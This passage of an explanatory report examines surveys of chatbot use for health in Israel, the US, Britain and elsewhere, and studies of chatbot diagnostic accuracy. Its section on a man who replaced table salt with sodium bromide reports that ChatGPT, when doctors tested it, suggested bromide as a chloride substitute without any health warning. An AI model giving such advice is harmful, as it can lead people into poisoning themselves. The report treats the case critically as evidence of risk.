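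But the web address of SSRS's page about the poll describes the figure as a share of AI users. The questionnaire or the topline (a pollster's list of exact questions and results) would show whether that is correct, but neither appears to be public.

Other polls suggest that the web address is right. KFF found a month later that only 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, so it is hard to see how 51% could have used it to make important health decisions without a professional.

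If the 51% is a share of people who use AI for health, who are about a third of adults, it equals 17% of all adults. If it is a share of everyone who uses a chatbot for any purpose, which was 49% of adults in Pew's February 2026 survey, it equals 25%. Both are large numbers of people, but less than half the country. The margin of error is also larger for a subgroup. SSRS gives 3.5 percentage points for the full sample of 1,007, and it would be about 6 for a third of that sample.

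The same poll's figure of 62% for using AI to understand symptoms also needs care, because reports differ on whom it covers. AuntMinnie's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* gives it as a share of people who used AI for health purposes, while CIDRAP gives it as a share of people who use AI. The first reading implies that about 20% of all adults use AI to understand symptoms, and the second about 30%. Pew's figure is 25%.

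Similarly, in Israel, The Jerusalem Post reported the Neaman Institute study's 78% as a share of all respondents rather than of the group it was calculated from.

### Britain, Saudi Arabia and surveys of many countries

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports its results side by side as shares of chatbot users and of all adults. The polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults from an online panel between March 24 and 30, 2026. About 72% had used a chatbot. Of those users, 36% had used one for health advice in addition to contacting a GP or another part of the National Health Service (NHS), and 21% had used one instead of contacting the NHS. These groups make up 25% and 15% of all adults.

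Respondents could choose both answers, so adding the two figures could count some people twice. But the researchers asked 866 people, or 41% of the sample before weighting, their later questions about health use. That group seems to include people who used a chatbot only for mental health support. If so, 41% is the broadest British figure, and it is still 13 points below Assuta's.

The highest figure comes from Saudi Arabia. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* (Alzahrani, Almarghalani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66.3% of 735 participants had used ChatGPT for health-related purposes at least once. The researchers recruited them in the west of the country between July and November 2025, through social media, WhatsApp, university email lists and community centres. Over a third were students and 42% were aged 18 to 24. Use was 82.3% in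 that age group and 41.0% among people aged 45 and over.

The researchers warn that 66.3% describes their participants and is not an estimate for the population. The participants' ages explain a good part of the high figure. If their age mix had roughly matched that of Israeli adults (about 15% aged 18 to 24, 38% aged 25 to 44 and 47% older), the figure would have been about 56%. This adjustment does not correct for the effect of recruiting people online for a survey about ChatGPT.

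"Health-related purposes" was also a broad category. Participants most often asked for advice on beauty products, then on vitamins and dietary supplements. Only 29.9% said they were likely to use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves, and 45.7% said they were unlikely to.

An older survey of the region gives a far lower figure, though it is again unclear which respondents the percentage is based on. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* (Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,886 online responses collected from 21 Arab countries in May 2024, and reports that 26.4% of participants used chatbots for health. The 2,461 users were 26.4% of the 9,337 people who had heard of AI chatbots, but 19% of all participants.

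Surveys that ask the same question in many countries should make comparison easier. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) interviewed 16,006 people online in 16 countries. Politis' *Public Confidence in Health Information Falls as AI Use Rises* reports that 35% use AI for health. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Most people in the UAE now use AI to look after their health* gives a figure of 59% for the United Arab Emirates, so at least one country in the region is above Assuta's 54% for Israel.

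The consulting firm EY surveyed people in 23 countries, including 1,000 in Germany. *One in Four Germans Turn to AI for Health Advice, Study Reveals* (osna.fm) reports that 23% of the Germans had used AI in the past six months to get health information quickly without a doctor's appointment. Across all 23 countries, 84% of respondents had used AI in that time (EY, 2026), so the samples probably overrepresent AI users.

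### What can be compared

The table lists the surveys from 2025 and 2026. Questions in quotation marks are in the pollster's own words, and the others are described because their exact wording is unavailable.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | Base | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Assuta | Reported January 2026 | Unknown | "Israelis" | Sometimes use AI to assess their medical condition | 54% |
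| Saudi Arabia, Alzahrani and colleagues | July 4 to November 20, 2025 | 735 volunteers, mostly recruited online | Participants | "Ever used ChatGPT for health-related purposes?" | 66.3% |
| US, West Health-Gallup | October 27 to December 22, 2025 | 5,660, random panel | All adults | Used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days | About 25% |
| US, Rock Health | December 1 to 23, 2025 | 8,000 online, matched to census | All adults | Ever used a chatbot for any of four kinds of health information | 32% |
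| US, SSRS for Ohio State | January 16 to 20, 2026 | 1,007, random panel | Probably AI users | Used AI for an important health decision without a professional | 51% |
| US, KFF | Late February 2026 | National poll | All adults | Used AI for health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
| 16 countries, Edelman | February 28 to March 11, 2026 | 16,006 online | All respondents | Use AI for health | 35% |
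| Germany, EY | Published March 2026 | 1,000 | All respondents | Used AI in the past six months for quick health information without an appointment | 23% |
| UK, King's College London | March 24 to 30, 2026 | 2,093, online panel | All adults | Used a chatbot "for health advice instead of contacting a GP or other NHS service" | 15% |
| US, Pew Research Center | June 22 to 28, 2026 | 3,488, random panel | All adults | "Do you ever use" chatbots "to figure out what's causing symptoms" | 25% |

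Comparisons are safest within a single survey, such as between Rock Health's 16% and 32% or between Edelman's results for different countries. Edelman's country comparisons still need some caution, because people who join online panels differ more from the rest of the population in countries where fewer people are online.

If a pollster reports how many people were in each group, a percentage of one group can be recalculated as a percentage of another. Figures for different time periods can't be converted this way, because the totals don't show how many of the people in KFF's past-year figure had also asked AI within West Health-Gallup's 30-day period.

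Which answers count as using AI can make an even bigger difference. In October 2025 Pew asked Americans how often they get health information from AI chatbots. About 2 in 10 said at least sometimes, according to PBS. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports from the same survey that 7% do so often or extremely often and 59% never do. If Assuta counted only people who use AI at least sometimes, the fair comparison is about 20%, and Israel is far ahead. The American figure rises to as much as 41% if Assuta counted everyone except those who said "never".

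That 41% is higher than the 34% Pew found eight months later, even though more Americans were using chatbots by then. The later survey had people answer yes or no to each of eight reasons, and some people who would say they "rarely" get health information from a chatbot probably said no to all eight.

### Why openness to AI in care fell while use rose

In the Ohio State poll, openness to AI in care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and the share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the 10-point drop in openness is roughly twice what chance could easily produce. Over much the same period, personal use of AI doubled in Rock Health's surveys.

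These results are compatible because some questions concern patients' own use of AI and others concern its use by healthcare providers. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a test result chooses when to ask, sees the answer and can ignore it. When a hospital uses AI to read a scan, the patient may not know. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 46% of Americans surveyed in June 2026 were unsure whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. Some 63% wanted more say over it, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

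In the British survey, 88% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, but 49% opposed the NHS using AI to help with clinical decisions, more than in any other age group. Among those aged 65 and over, 46% had used a chatbot and 36% were opposed.

Ravi Tripathi, the Ohio State centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the American fall in openness to a normal hype cycle and expects a recovery within two to five years. He may be right, but a desire for control would better explain the British result, because the young people who were most opposed were also among the heaviest users.

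Assuta's survey was about Israelis' own use of AI, so its 54% figure isn't evidence that they would welcome AI in a hospital, including one of Assuta's.

### Whether the 54% stands out

Israel's younger population explains very little of its lead over the United States. Roughly a quarter of Israeli adults are aged 18 to 29, 37% are 30 to 49, and the rest are split about evenly between those aged 50 to 64 and those 65 and over. If American adults had the same age mix, Pew's figure for them would rise only from 34% to about 35%.

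General use of chatbots probably explains much more of the difference. In Pew's survey, 51% of Americans use chatbots and 34% use them for health, so about two-thirds of users ask about health. In Britain, the share is a little under three-fifths. In Israel, the Internet Association's survey of May 2026 found that 88% of internet users use ChatGPT. If the same were true of all adults, Assuta's 54% would equal 61% of ChatGPT users. If a tenth of adults were offline and didn't use it, the share would be 68%. On these rough numbers, Israelis who use chatbots are about as likely as American users to ask about their health, and somewhat more likely than British users. The main difference from the United States is that more Israelis use chatbots at all.

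The type of sample could explain some of the remaining difference, but probably not all of it. Suppose Assuta surveyed only 500 people, all from a web panel, and the true figure for people online was at the bottom of the margin of error, 49.6%. If a tenth of adults were offline and never used AI, the national figure would be 44.6%. That is still well above Pew's 34%, though only slightly above the 41% of Americans who get health information from chatbots at least rarely.

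Trust is even harder to compare. In Rock Health's American survey, 56% of people who used AI for health trusted health information from chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 15% of everyone else. Across both groups, that is about 28% of adults. Assuta's 56% is twice that share if it describes all Israelis, but if Assuta asked only users, it is the same as the figure for American users.

Israelis probably use AI for their health more than Americans do, mainly because they use AI more for everything. But the Assuta survey's 54% is weak evidence of a large gap. Globes reported that a Maccabi survey, with a known sample of 1,100 Israelis, found that 32% use AI for medical information. Rock Health and KFF found the same percentage in the United States.

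## Why do people ask AI about their health, and what do they do next?

Long waits for specialists are an obvious explanation for why so many Israelis ask chatbots about their health. *One million Israelis waited over a month for specialist care, survey shows* (Hadar, 2026) reports that more than three million people aged 20 and over saw a specialist in 2025, according to the Central Bureau of Statistics' Social Survey. About a million waited more than a month for an appointment, including more than 300,000 who waited over three months. Some 1.2 million people, or 19% of adults, used private medicine, mainly to be seen sooner.

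Only 37% of people who needed a specialist got an appointment within two weeks, according to the Russian-language news site IsraelInfo (2026). MigNews (2026), another Russian-language outlet, reports from the same survey that 67% of patients waited more than two weeks for a gastroenterologist and 60% for a neurologist or urologist.

Yet 96% of Israelis are satisfied with their family doctor, Walla (2026) reported in its coverage of the survey. IsraelInfo describes the figure more narrowly, as satisfaction with how family doctors treat their patients. A person can like the doctor's manner and still be unhappy about the wait, and waits for family doctors are growing too. In July 2026, Hadar wrote that some people have to wait as long as two weeks to see a family doctor, and listed an ageing population, a shortage of doctors and a large volume of digital requests among the causes.

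Israelis face obstacles to care besides waiting. In a survey that the insurer Phoenix sponsored, 27% of Israelis had put off or given up on seeing a specialist because the process was so complicated, and 34% hadn't known what the treatment would cost or how much they would get back. Ynet (2026) published these results as paid content, and Phoenix has an interest in them because it sells health insurance.

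All these figures rely on what people remember, but the Health Ministry has measured some waits from records. Israel National News (2026) reports that the median time from a doctor's referral to an MRI scan fell from 37 days to 35 in 2025, although demand rose by 8.8%. The average was 55 days, so a minority must have waited far longer than the typical patient. Israel's waits are still short by international standards, but *From one week to four months* (Hadar, 2026) describes large gaps between hospitals and between health funds.

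No available study or survey shows that waiting times cause Israelis to use AI. About 18% of adults waited over a month for a specialist in 2025. Even if all of them had turned to a chatbot because of the wait, they would account for only a third of the 54% in Assuta's survey, though for more than half of the 32% in Maccabi's. This estimate leaves out people who waited in earlier years or gave up before booking.

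A comparison with the United States also doesn't suggest that long waits for care lead many Israelis to ask AI about their health. Israelis who use chatbots seem about as likely as American users to do so. If waits had that effect, we might expect a higher share in Israel, unless the cost of care has a similar effect on Americans.

### The reasons people give

The best surveys of people's reasons are American. For West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,660 people and asked the roughly 1,400 who had used AI for health in the past 30 days to answer yes or no to each of a list of possible reasons.

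KFF surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. It asked the 458 who had used AI for health in the past year whether each possible reason for doing so was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The margin of error for this group is 6 percentage points. TribLive (2026), a Pennsylvania news site, reports much higher figures from the same poll, apparently because it adds minor reasons to major ones.

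| Reason for using AI | West Health-Gallup: yes | KFF: major reason | KFF: major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 71% | 65% | 90% |
| Research before seeing a doctor | 59% | 41% | – |
| Research after seeing a doctor | 56% | – | – |
| Help outside normal hours | 42% | – | – |
| Test results arrived before a talk with the doctor | – | 28% | 59% |
| Embarrassment (West Health-Gallup) or privacy (KFF) | 18% | 36% | – |
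| Didn't want to pay for a visit | 27% | – | – |
| Couldn't afford a visit | 14% | 19% | 46% |
| No access to a doctor or appointment | 16% | 18% | 45% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% | – | – |

The wording differs between the surveys, so the rows match only roughly. A dash means that no figure is available.

Speed is the most common reason in both surveys. In West Health's, 71% wanted a quick answer, the same share wanted additional information, and 67% were curious about what AI would say. The percentages for the twelve reasons in the release add up to 483%, so the average user said yes to nearly five of them. This makes it hard to know which reason mattered, since someone who wanted a quick answer and also disliked paying for a visit might have asked ChatGPT even if the visit had been free. West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information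 (last 30 days)* gives figures up to three percentage points higher than the release, probably because it leaves out people who skipped a question.

Low-income users are much more likely to turn to AI because of cost, and younger users because of poor access to care. In West Health's survey, 32% of users who earned less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor, compared with 2% of those who earned $180,000 or more. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 said lacking a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

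Lack of time can lead people to ask AI about their health, much as lack of money can. Swenson and Sanders spoke to Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for a health problem or just keep an eye on it. She also used AI to understand her lab results after seeing an endocrinologist.

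Some of these reasons probably apply more than others in Israel. Chatbots answer at night there as they do in the United States, and Israelis also see test results online before they speak to a doctor. Cost should matter less, because every resident has public insurance and a visit to a family doctor costs little or nothing. But Hadar reported in November 2026 that households had directly paid almost a fifth of the 157.2 billion shekels that Israel spent on health in 2025. An Israeli deciding whether to pay for a private specialist might well ask a chatbot first.

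Israelis' high satisfaction with their family doctors suggests that feeling dismissed is a less common reason for asking AI there, but doesn't rule it out. West Health asked about any past provider, so even a person who likes their family doctor could answer yes because of one bad appointment with a specialist.

### Seeing a doctor afterwards

KFF found that 29% of American adults had asked AI about their physical health in the past year. Just over half of them, or 16% of all adults, did so partly to decide whether to see a doctor.

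In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Young adults were less likely to follow up about their physical health. Of all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked without following up, so almost three in five of these young users did not follow up.

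People who don't see a doctor after asking AI about their health aren't necessarily skipping care, since some questions, such as how much protein is in lentils, don't require a doctor. West Health's figures come closer to measuring how often AI replaces care. Among recent users, 14% said that because of what AI told them, they had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen. The margin of error, allowing for Gallup's weighting, is about 3 percentage points.

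West Health also reports that 84% of recent users "still saw" a provider, which may not conflict with KFF's lower figure of 58%. The 84% and 14% add up to 98%, so they may be the "no" and "yes" answers to one question about skipped visits. If so, the 84% would include people who neither planned nor made a visit.

The release converts the 14% into roughly 14 million Americans, but it also puts recent users at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Reaching 14 million would require about 100 million users. Perhaps Gallup asked everyone who had ever used AI for health, and the release mistakenly describes them as recent users. Either way, millions of Americans report having skipped a visit on AI's advice. The Ohio State poll's 51% isn't comparable, because it covers any important health decision made without a professional, not only skipped visits.

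Gallup's results don't show whether skipping the visit was a mistake. A person who stayed at home with a cold, and saved a doctor's time, would give the same answer as one who stayed at home with appendicitis and risked a burst appendix.

### Benefits that people report

Some users believe that AI has improved their care. West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* gives the exact questions, which are about whether an AI tool or chatbot has "ever" had a particular effect:

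- 47% said it had helped them feel more confident in talking to a provider.
- 22% said it had helped them catch a health problem earlier than they otherwise would have.
- 19% said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure.
- 11% said it had given them advice they thought was unsafe.

Confidence is a feeling, so people can report it reliably. It is harder for them to judge whether AI helped them find a problem earlier or avoid an unnecessary test, because they would have to know when the problem would have been found without AI, or what the skipped test would have shown. Between 15% and 20% of respondents chose "not sure" for each question, and arguably more should have. People can also recognise unsafe advice only if they know enough to see the danger, so the 11% figure may be too low.

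None of these surveys measured an effect on anyone's health or on the number of doctor visits. To measure either, researchers would need medical records and a comparison with similar people who hadn't used AI. Chatbot companies can count conversations directly, and OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to TribLive. But OpenAI can't tell from its logs who then went to a doctor.

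### Reassurance and worry

A British survey found a much higher rate of delayed care. Employee Benefits, a trade magazine, reports that 59% of people who use AI to check symptoms had put off speaking to a healthcare professional because the tool reassured them. Axa Health, which sells private medical insurance, sponsored the survey of 2,000 people, both users and non-users of AI. The article doesn't give the survey dates or sampling method.

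Axa Health has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Heather Smith, responded to the results by saying that people need access to "simple, trusted support", which is close to a description of what health insurers offer. This interest doesn't make the 59% figure false, and the survey also had results that favour AI. For example, 78% of AI users said it had helped them understand medical terms, test results or treatment plans.

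Much of the difference between Axa's 59% and West Health's 14% could come from the questions. Axa's figure includes delays as short as putting off a phone call until the next morning, while West Health counted only people who didn't see a provider at all. Axa's figure also covers only people who check symptoms, whereas many of West Health's users had asked about things like nutrition, which rarely lead to an appointment.

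In King's College London's British survey, 15% of adults had used a chatbot instead of contacting the NHS, and 25% had used one in addition to the NHS. Depending on how much these groups overlap, the first made up between 38% and 60% of those who had used a chatbot for health advice. Axa's 59% is therefore not implausibly high for Britain, although it is the weaker figure because Axa published no method.

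In Axa's survey, 57% said AI had made them more worried and led them to seek appointments they didn't need, nearly as many as had put off care. 59% said one answer "always" or "often" led to another question. Of the AI users, 93% had checked symptoms late at night, when there is usually no doctor to ask.

AI may reassure some people out of seeing a doctor and alarm others into seeing one. If both effects are common, the total number of appointments could stay the same, but with more anxious patients who are well and fewer calm patients who are ill. If AI mostly reassures people who are well and alarms people who are ill, more appointments could go to those who need them. The surveys can't show which is happening, because nobody examined the respondents. The difference matters a good deal to Israeli family doctors, who already struggle with digital requests.

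### Keeping it from the doctor

A doctor can correct a chatbot's mistake only if the patient mentions what the chatbot said. EMARKETER's *Gen Z is most likely to hide AI health use from doctors* covers a February 2026 survey of 1,186 American adults. About one in five said they had hidden their use of AI for health from their doctor, and another one in four said they would. Among those who hide it, 39% worry that the doctor will judge them and 31% think the doctor would dismiss anything that came from AI.

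The one in five who had hidden their use of AI for health are more likely to be a share of people who use AI than of all adults, or the sample may have included unusually many AI users. About a third of adults use AI for health, so if one in five of all adults had hidden it, roughly three in five users would have done so, which seems too many.

Doctors seem less hostile than these patients expect. The appointment-booking company Zocdoc surveyed 1,000 American clinicians, and EMARKETER reports that 77% of physicians said patients who bring AI-generated information ask thoughtful questions. About 60% would rather have patients use AI than search Google directly. But 74% thought AI's health answers could spread misinformation, so many doctors must hold both views. Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that he loves it when patients arrive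 with "more evolved questions", but he called AI "an assistant but not an expert".

Patients may also not tell their doctor about a conversation with a chatbot because they don't think it's relevant. But the doctor needs to know if a patient has started taking something or changed their diet because of it.

### A man who replaced his salt

In August 2025 three doctors at the University of Washington in Seattle published the case of a 60-year-old man who came to serious harm (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*). He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride), wanted to remove chloride from his diet, and consulted ChatGPT. For the next three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online.

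He then came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes how the doctors found the cause. He was hallucinating, and he was very thirsty but afraid to drink the water people offered him. His blood test showed too much chloride, but his other results weren't consistent with that. The doctors consulted the poison control department and worked out that the test was registering another substance as chloride. Bromide is chemically similar enough to cause this error, and his bromide level was about 230 times higher than the normal range.

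Doctors diagnosed the man with bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromide can pass through chloride channels in nerve cells, which disrupts the brain's electrical activity. He spent three weeks in hospital, where doctors corrected the salts in his blood and gave him an antipsychotic drug. He recovered and was still stable two weeks after he left. He told the doctors about ChatGPT only once he had begun to improve, so they had to identify the poison without knowing why he had taken it.

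The laboratory measured the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it is known only from the man's own account. Live Science writes that the chatbot suggested replacing chloride with bromide, but The Jerusalem Post quotes his doctors as saying that they had no access to his conversation log and would never know with certainty what he had read. The man recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", according to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*. If ChatGPT wrote that, he ignored an important hint, although a warning that bromide is poisonous would have been far better.

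When the doctors asked ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride and gave no health warning. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him, because a chatbot's reply depends on the exact wording and the earlier conversation. Based on the timing, the doctors thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, which are now several generations old.

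This single case shows that this kind of harm can happen, and how. A person asked about chemistry and got an answer that was reasonable for a swimming pool, but nobody checked whether the question was about food. The doctors thought it highly unlikely that a human doctor would have suggested sodium bromide. Their report is also useful to other doctors, who rarely see bromism now and might not think to test for it.

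A single case can't show how often such harm occurs. Tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every day, so even a very rare mistake would injure someone. Journals also publish cases because they are unusual. If a chatbot persuades a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, his doctors have little reason to write it up. But some injuries must go unnoticed because the patient never mentions the chatbot.

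The case also cannot show that the man would have been safe without AI. He already wanted to remove chloride from his diet, and he might have found bromide through an ordinary search. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) notes that medicines and supplements containing bromine still cause bromism.

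## How accurate is AI when patients use it themselves?

Chatbots that can identify an illness from a doctor's written summary often fail to help ordinary people identify it. In a British trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in no more than 34.5%.

News stories about the accuracy of medical AI can refer to very different uses. Sometimes a model is given a written case that includes everything needed to solve it. Sometimes it is part of a clinic's own system, which uses the patient's medical record and answers to its questions to advise a doctor. And sometimes a person with no medical training types a question into ChatGPT at home, which is probably what most of the 54% in Assuta's survey do.

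### Solving written cases

The most impressive recent scores come from written cases. On October 22, 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

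Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same system. Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil. The physician or the AI can then ask about the patient's history, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the complete file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wasn't useful. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as possible problems.

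Within MAI-DxO, one model takes five roles. It keeps a ranked list of likely illnesses, picks tests, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, objects to expensive tests that would add little, and checks its own work for consistency. These roles seem to matter less than the model behind them. Sizov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors in Complex Cases*, writes that much of the improvement comes from stronger base models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Results in the 2025 paper also suggest that the base model matters. Without the five roles, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the cases and the company's later model o3 solved 78.6%.

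Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, contrasts this design with multiple-choice exams. He says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that no patient ever came to see him "with a nice summary". But the gatekeeper is a far better source of information than most patients. It has the whole case file, including every recorded symptom, and answers in clinical language. It can also supply the result of a CT scan on request, which patients at home can't do.

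The comparison with physicians is also limited because they were generalists working alone, while a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such unusual cases. No real patients took part, so the scores can't show whether anyone would get better treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system themselves.

### An AI interview before the doctor's visit

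An Israeli-led study tested an AI system on real patients. Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic in Los Angeles, in July 2024. The patients were adults with common complaints, such as coughs, urinary symptoms and sore eyes. The system, which was made by the Israeli start-up K Health and is not a public chatbot, questioned each patient in a chat, read their medical record and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. The patient then had a video visit with a doctor, who made the decision.

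Four experienced doctors later rated the AI's advice and the physician's decision. According to Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?*, they rated the AI's advice better in 21% of visits, the physician's decision better in 11%, and the two equal in 68%. They rated 77% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. These were only about 13 and 21 of the 461 visits, so a few different ratings would have changed that comparison substantially.

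K Health funded the study of its own product, but the raters weren't involved in the visits they judged, which offers some protection against bias. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know which physicians had looked at the AI's suggestions. If many did and simply agreed, that would explain some of the identical ratings.

The system also differs from ChatGPT in ways that probably helped its results. K Health trained it on millions of medical records to estimate how likely each diagnosis is, as Zeltzer explains in Ynetnews' *AI beats doctors in accuracy of diagnoses and treatment, study finds*. It gave no recommendation in about a fifth of cases because its confidence was low, so the 21% and 11% describe only the cases where its confidence was higher. A chatbot used at home may have no medical record to read and usually answers whatever it is asked.

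Physicians did better than the AI when seeing the patient helped. Zeltzer gives the example of a person with COVID-19 who reports shortness of breath. The AI would send them to an emergency department, while a doctor on a video call might notice that they are breathing normally and have a blocked nose.

### The Oxford trial

Bean's team gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person in the scenario should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

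On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases but chose the right level of care in only about 56%. People who used the models chose the right level of care in no more than 44.2% of cases. The control group did at least as well as the chatbot users, both at naming a condition and at choosing the right level of care.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the trial's drop from about 95% to 34.5% largely to users giving incomplete or inaccurate information. For example, one participant whose scenario described gallstones told the chatbot about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but not where the pain was. Pain under the right ribs would have pointed to the gallbladder. The chatbot suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted it.

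But users' messages explain only about half of the drop. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of its conversations, yet only about a third of participants put one in their final answer. Out of 100 cases, about 30 went wrong between the written scenario and the chatbot's reply, and another 30 or so between the reply and the participant's conclusion. A chatbot may list gallstones along with indigestion, gastritis and an ulcer, leaving the user to decide which to take seriously.

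The participants weren't ill, which could have affected the result in either direction. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to read the reply carefully. But they may be frightened or in too much pain to type much, and unlike the participants, they haven't just read a tidy description of their symptoms.

The models are also old. In 2025, GPT-4o solved under half of Microsoft's hard cases and was already far behind o3. A newer model would probably do better with the same incomplete message, and it might prompt the user to say where the pain was. But it can't account for a symptom that nobody mentions, and people could still choose the wrong item from a list.

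### One blood result, five patients

An omitted fact can matter a great deal. Suppose someone gets a blood test result and types, "My haemoglobin is 11.6 and it's marked low. Is that bad?" Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. The usual lower limit is about 12 grams per decilitre for women and 13 for men, so 11.6 is slightly low for either.

The most common explanation is a shortage of iron. A reasonable short answer would be to eat more iron and see a family doctor in the next few weeks, but whether that is good advice depends on the person asking.

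| What the message left out | What 11.6 may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A woman of 30 with heavy periods | Low iron from blood loss | See a family doctor in the next few weeks and test ferritin |
| A woman five months pregnant | Normal for this stage | Mention it at the next pregnancy check-up |
| A man of 68 with no symptoms | Slow bleeding in the gut, possibly from a tumour | See a doctor soon, test iron and probably examine the bowel |
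| Someone on a blood thinner whose stools turned black yesterday | Bleeding in the stomach or gut now | Go to an emergency department |
| A carrier of thalassaemia whose result has been the same for years | A harmless inherited trait | Usually nothing |

The standard answer suits the 30-year-old woman and is only slightly too cautious for the pregnant woman. Doctors use a lower haemoglobin limit in pregnancy because the watery part of the blood increases faster than the red cells, which dilutes the haemoglobin.

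For the 68-year-old man, the same answer could be dangerous. Men don't lose blood every month, so when an older man is short of iron, doctors look for bleeding. If he only took iron tablets, his haemoglobin might rise and he might feel better while a bowel tumour kept growing.

The person on a blood thinner needs help the same day because of two facts they left out, the medicine and their black stools. Black stools can contain digested blood, but a person might find them embarrassing or not connect them with a blood test. People also forget to mention painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can make the stomach bleed, because they buy them without a prescription.

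Thalassaemia is an inherited condition that affects haemoglobin, and people who carry one copy of the gene are fairly common around the Mediterranean. Most are healthy but have small red cells and slightly low haemoglobin for life. Iron tablets won't help them unless they are also short of iron. Old results are the best clue. A reading of 11.6 every year is reassuring, but a fall from 14.5 to 11.6 in a year is a reason to find out what has changed.

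Users can give a chatbot most of these facts by telling it their age, sex, medicines, symptoms and earlier results, and by uploading the whole test sheet instead of typing in one number, but many won't think to do this.

### When the chatbot leads the interview

The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask questions. Google tested this between June 2025 and April 2026 with 13,917 users of its Fitbit app, who described their real symptoms. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned them to five chatbots based on Google's Gemini.

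One of the five was close to an ordinary chatbot. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash with an instruction to keep to health topics, and users decided what to tell it. The other four interviewed users before giving their final suggestions. Two of these used the questions that medical students learn, such as when the problem began, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two generated their own questions.

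The researchers counted a chatbot as correct if one of its five suggestions matched the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a doctor or other provider. The interviewing chatbots were correct about three-quarters of the time, on average 27.57% more often than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot scored roughly 59% if that figure is a relative difference, or roughly 47% if it means percentage points. Chatbots that asked the standard medical questions were correct 77.5% of the time, and those that asked their own questions were correct 72.1% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

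For 517 of the conversations, clinicians also read the transcript and wrote their own list of possible diagnoses. The AI's lists were more accurate. When only one of the two lists included the right diagnosis, it was the AI's about two and a half times as often as the clinician's. The AI's advantage came from conversations that left the clinicians unsure, and the two did about equally well when the clinicians felt confident. The test was hard for the clinicians because they had to work from someone else's interview and couldn't ask their own questions.

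Google's three-quarters and the Oxford trial's 34.5% measure different things. Google scored the chatbot's list of suggestions, while Bean's team scored what people concluded. The closest Oxford figure is the two-thirds of GPT-4o conversations in which a relevant condition came up. Google's study doesn't show whether users picked out the right suggestion or acted sensibly on it, and it had no comparison group without AI.

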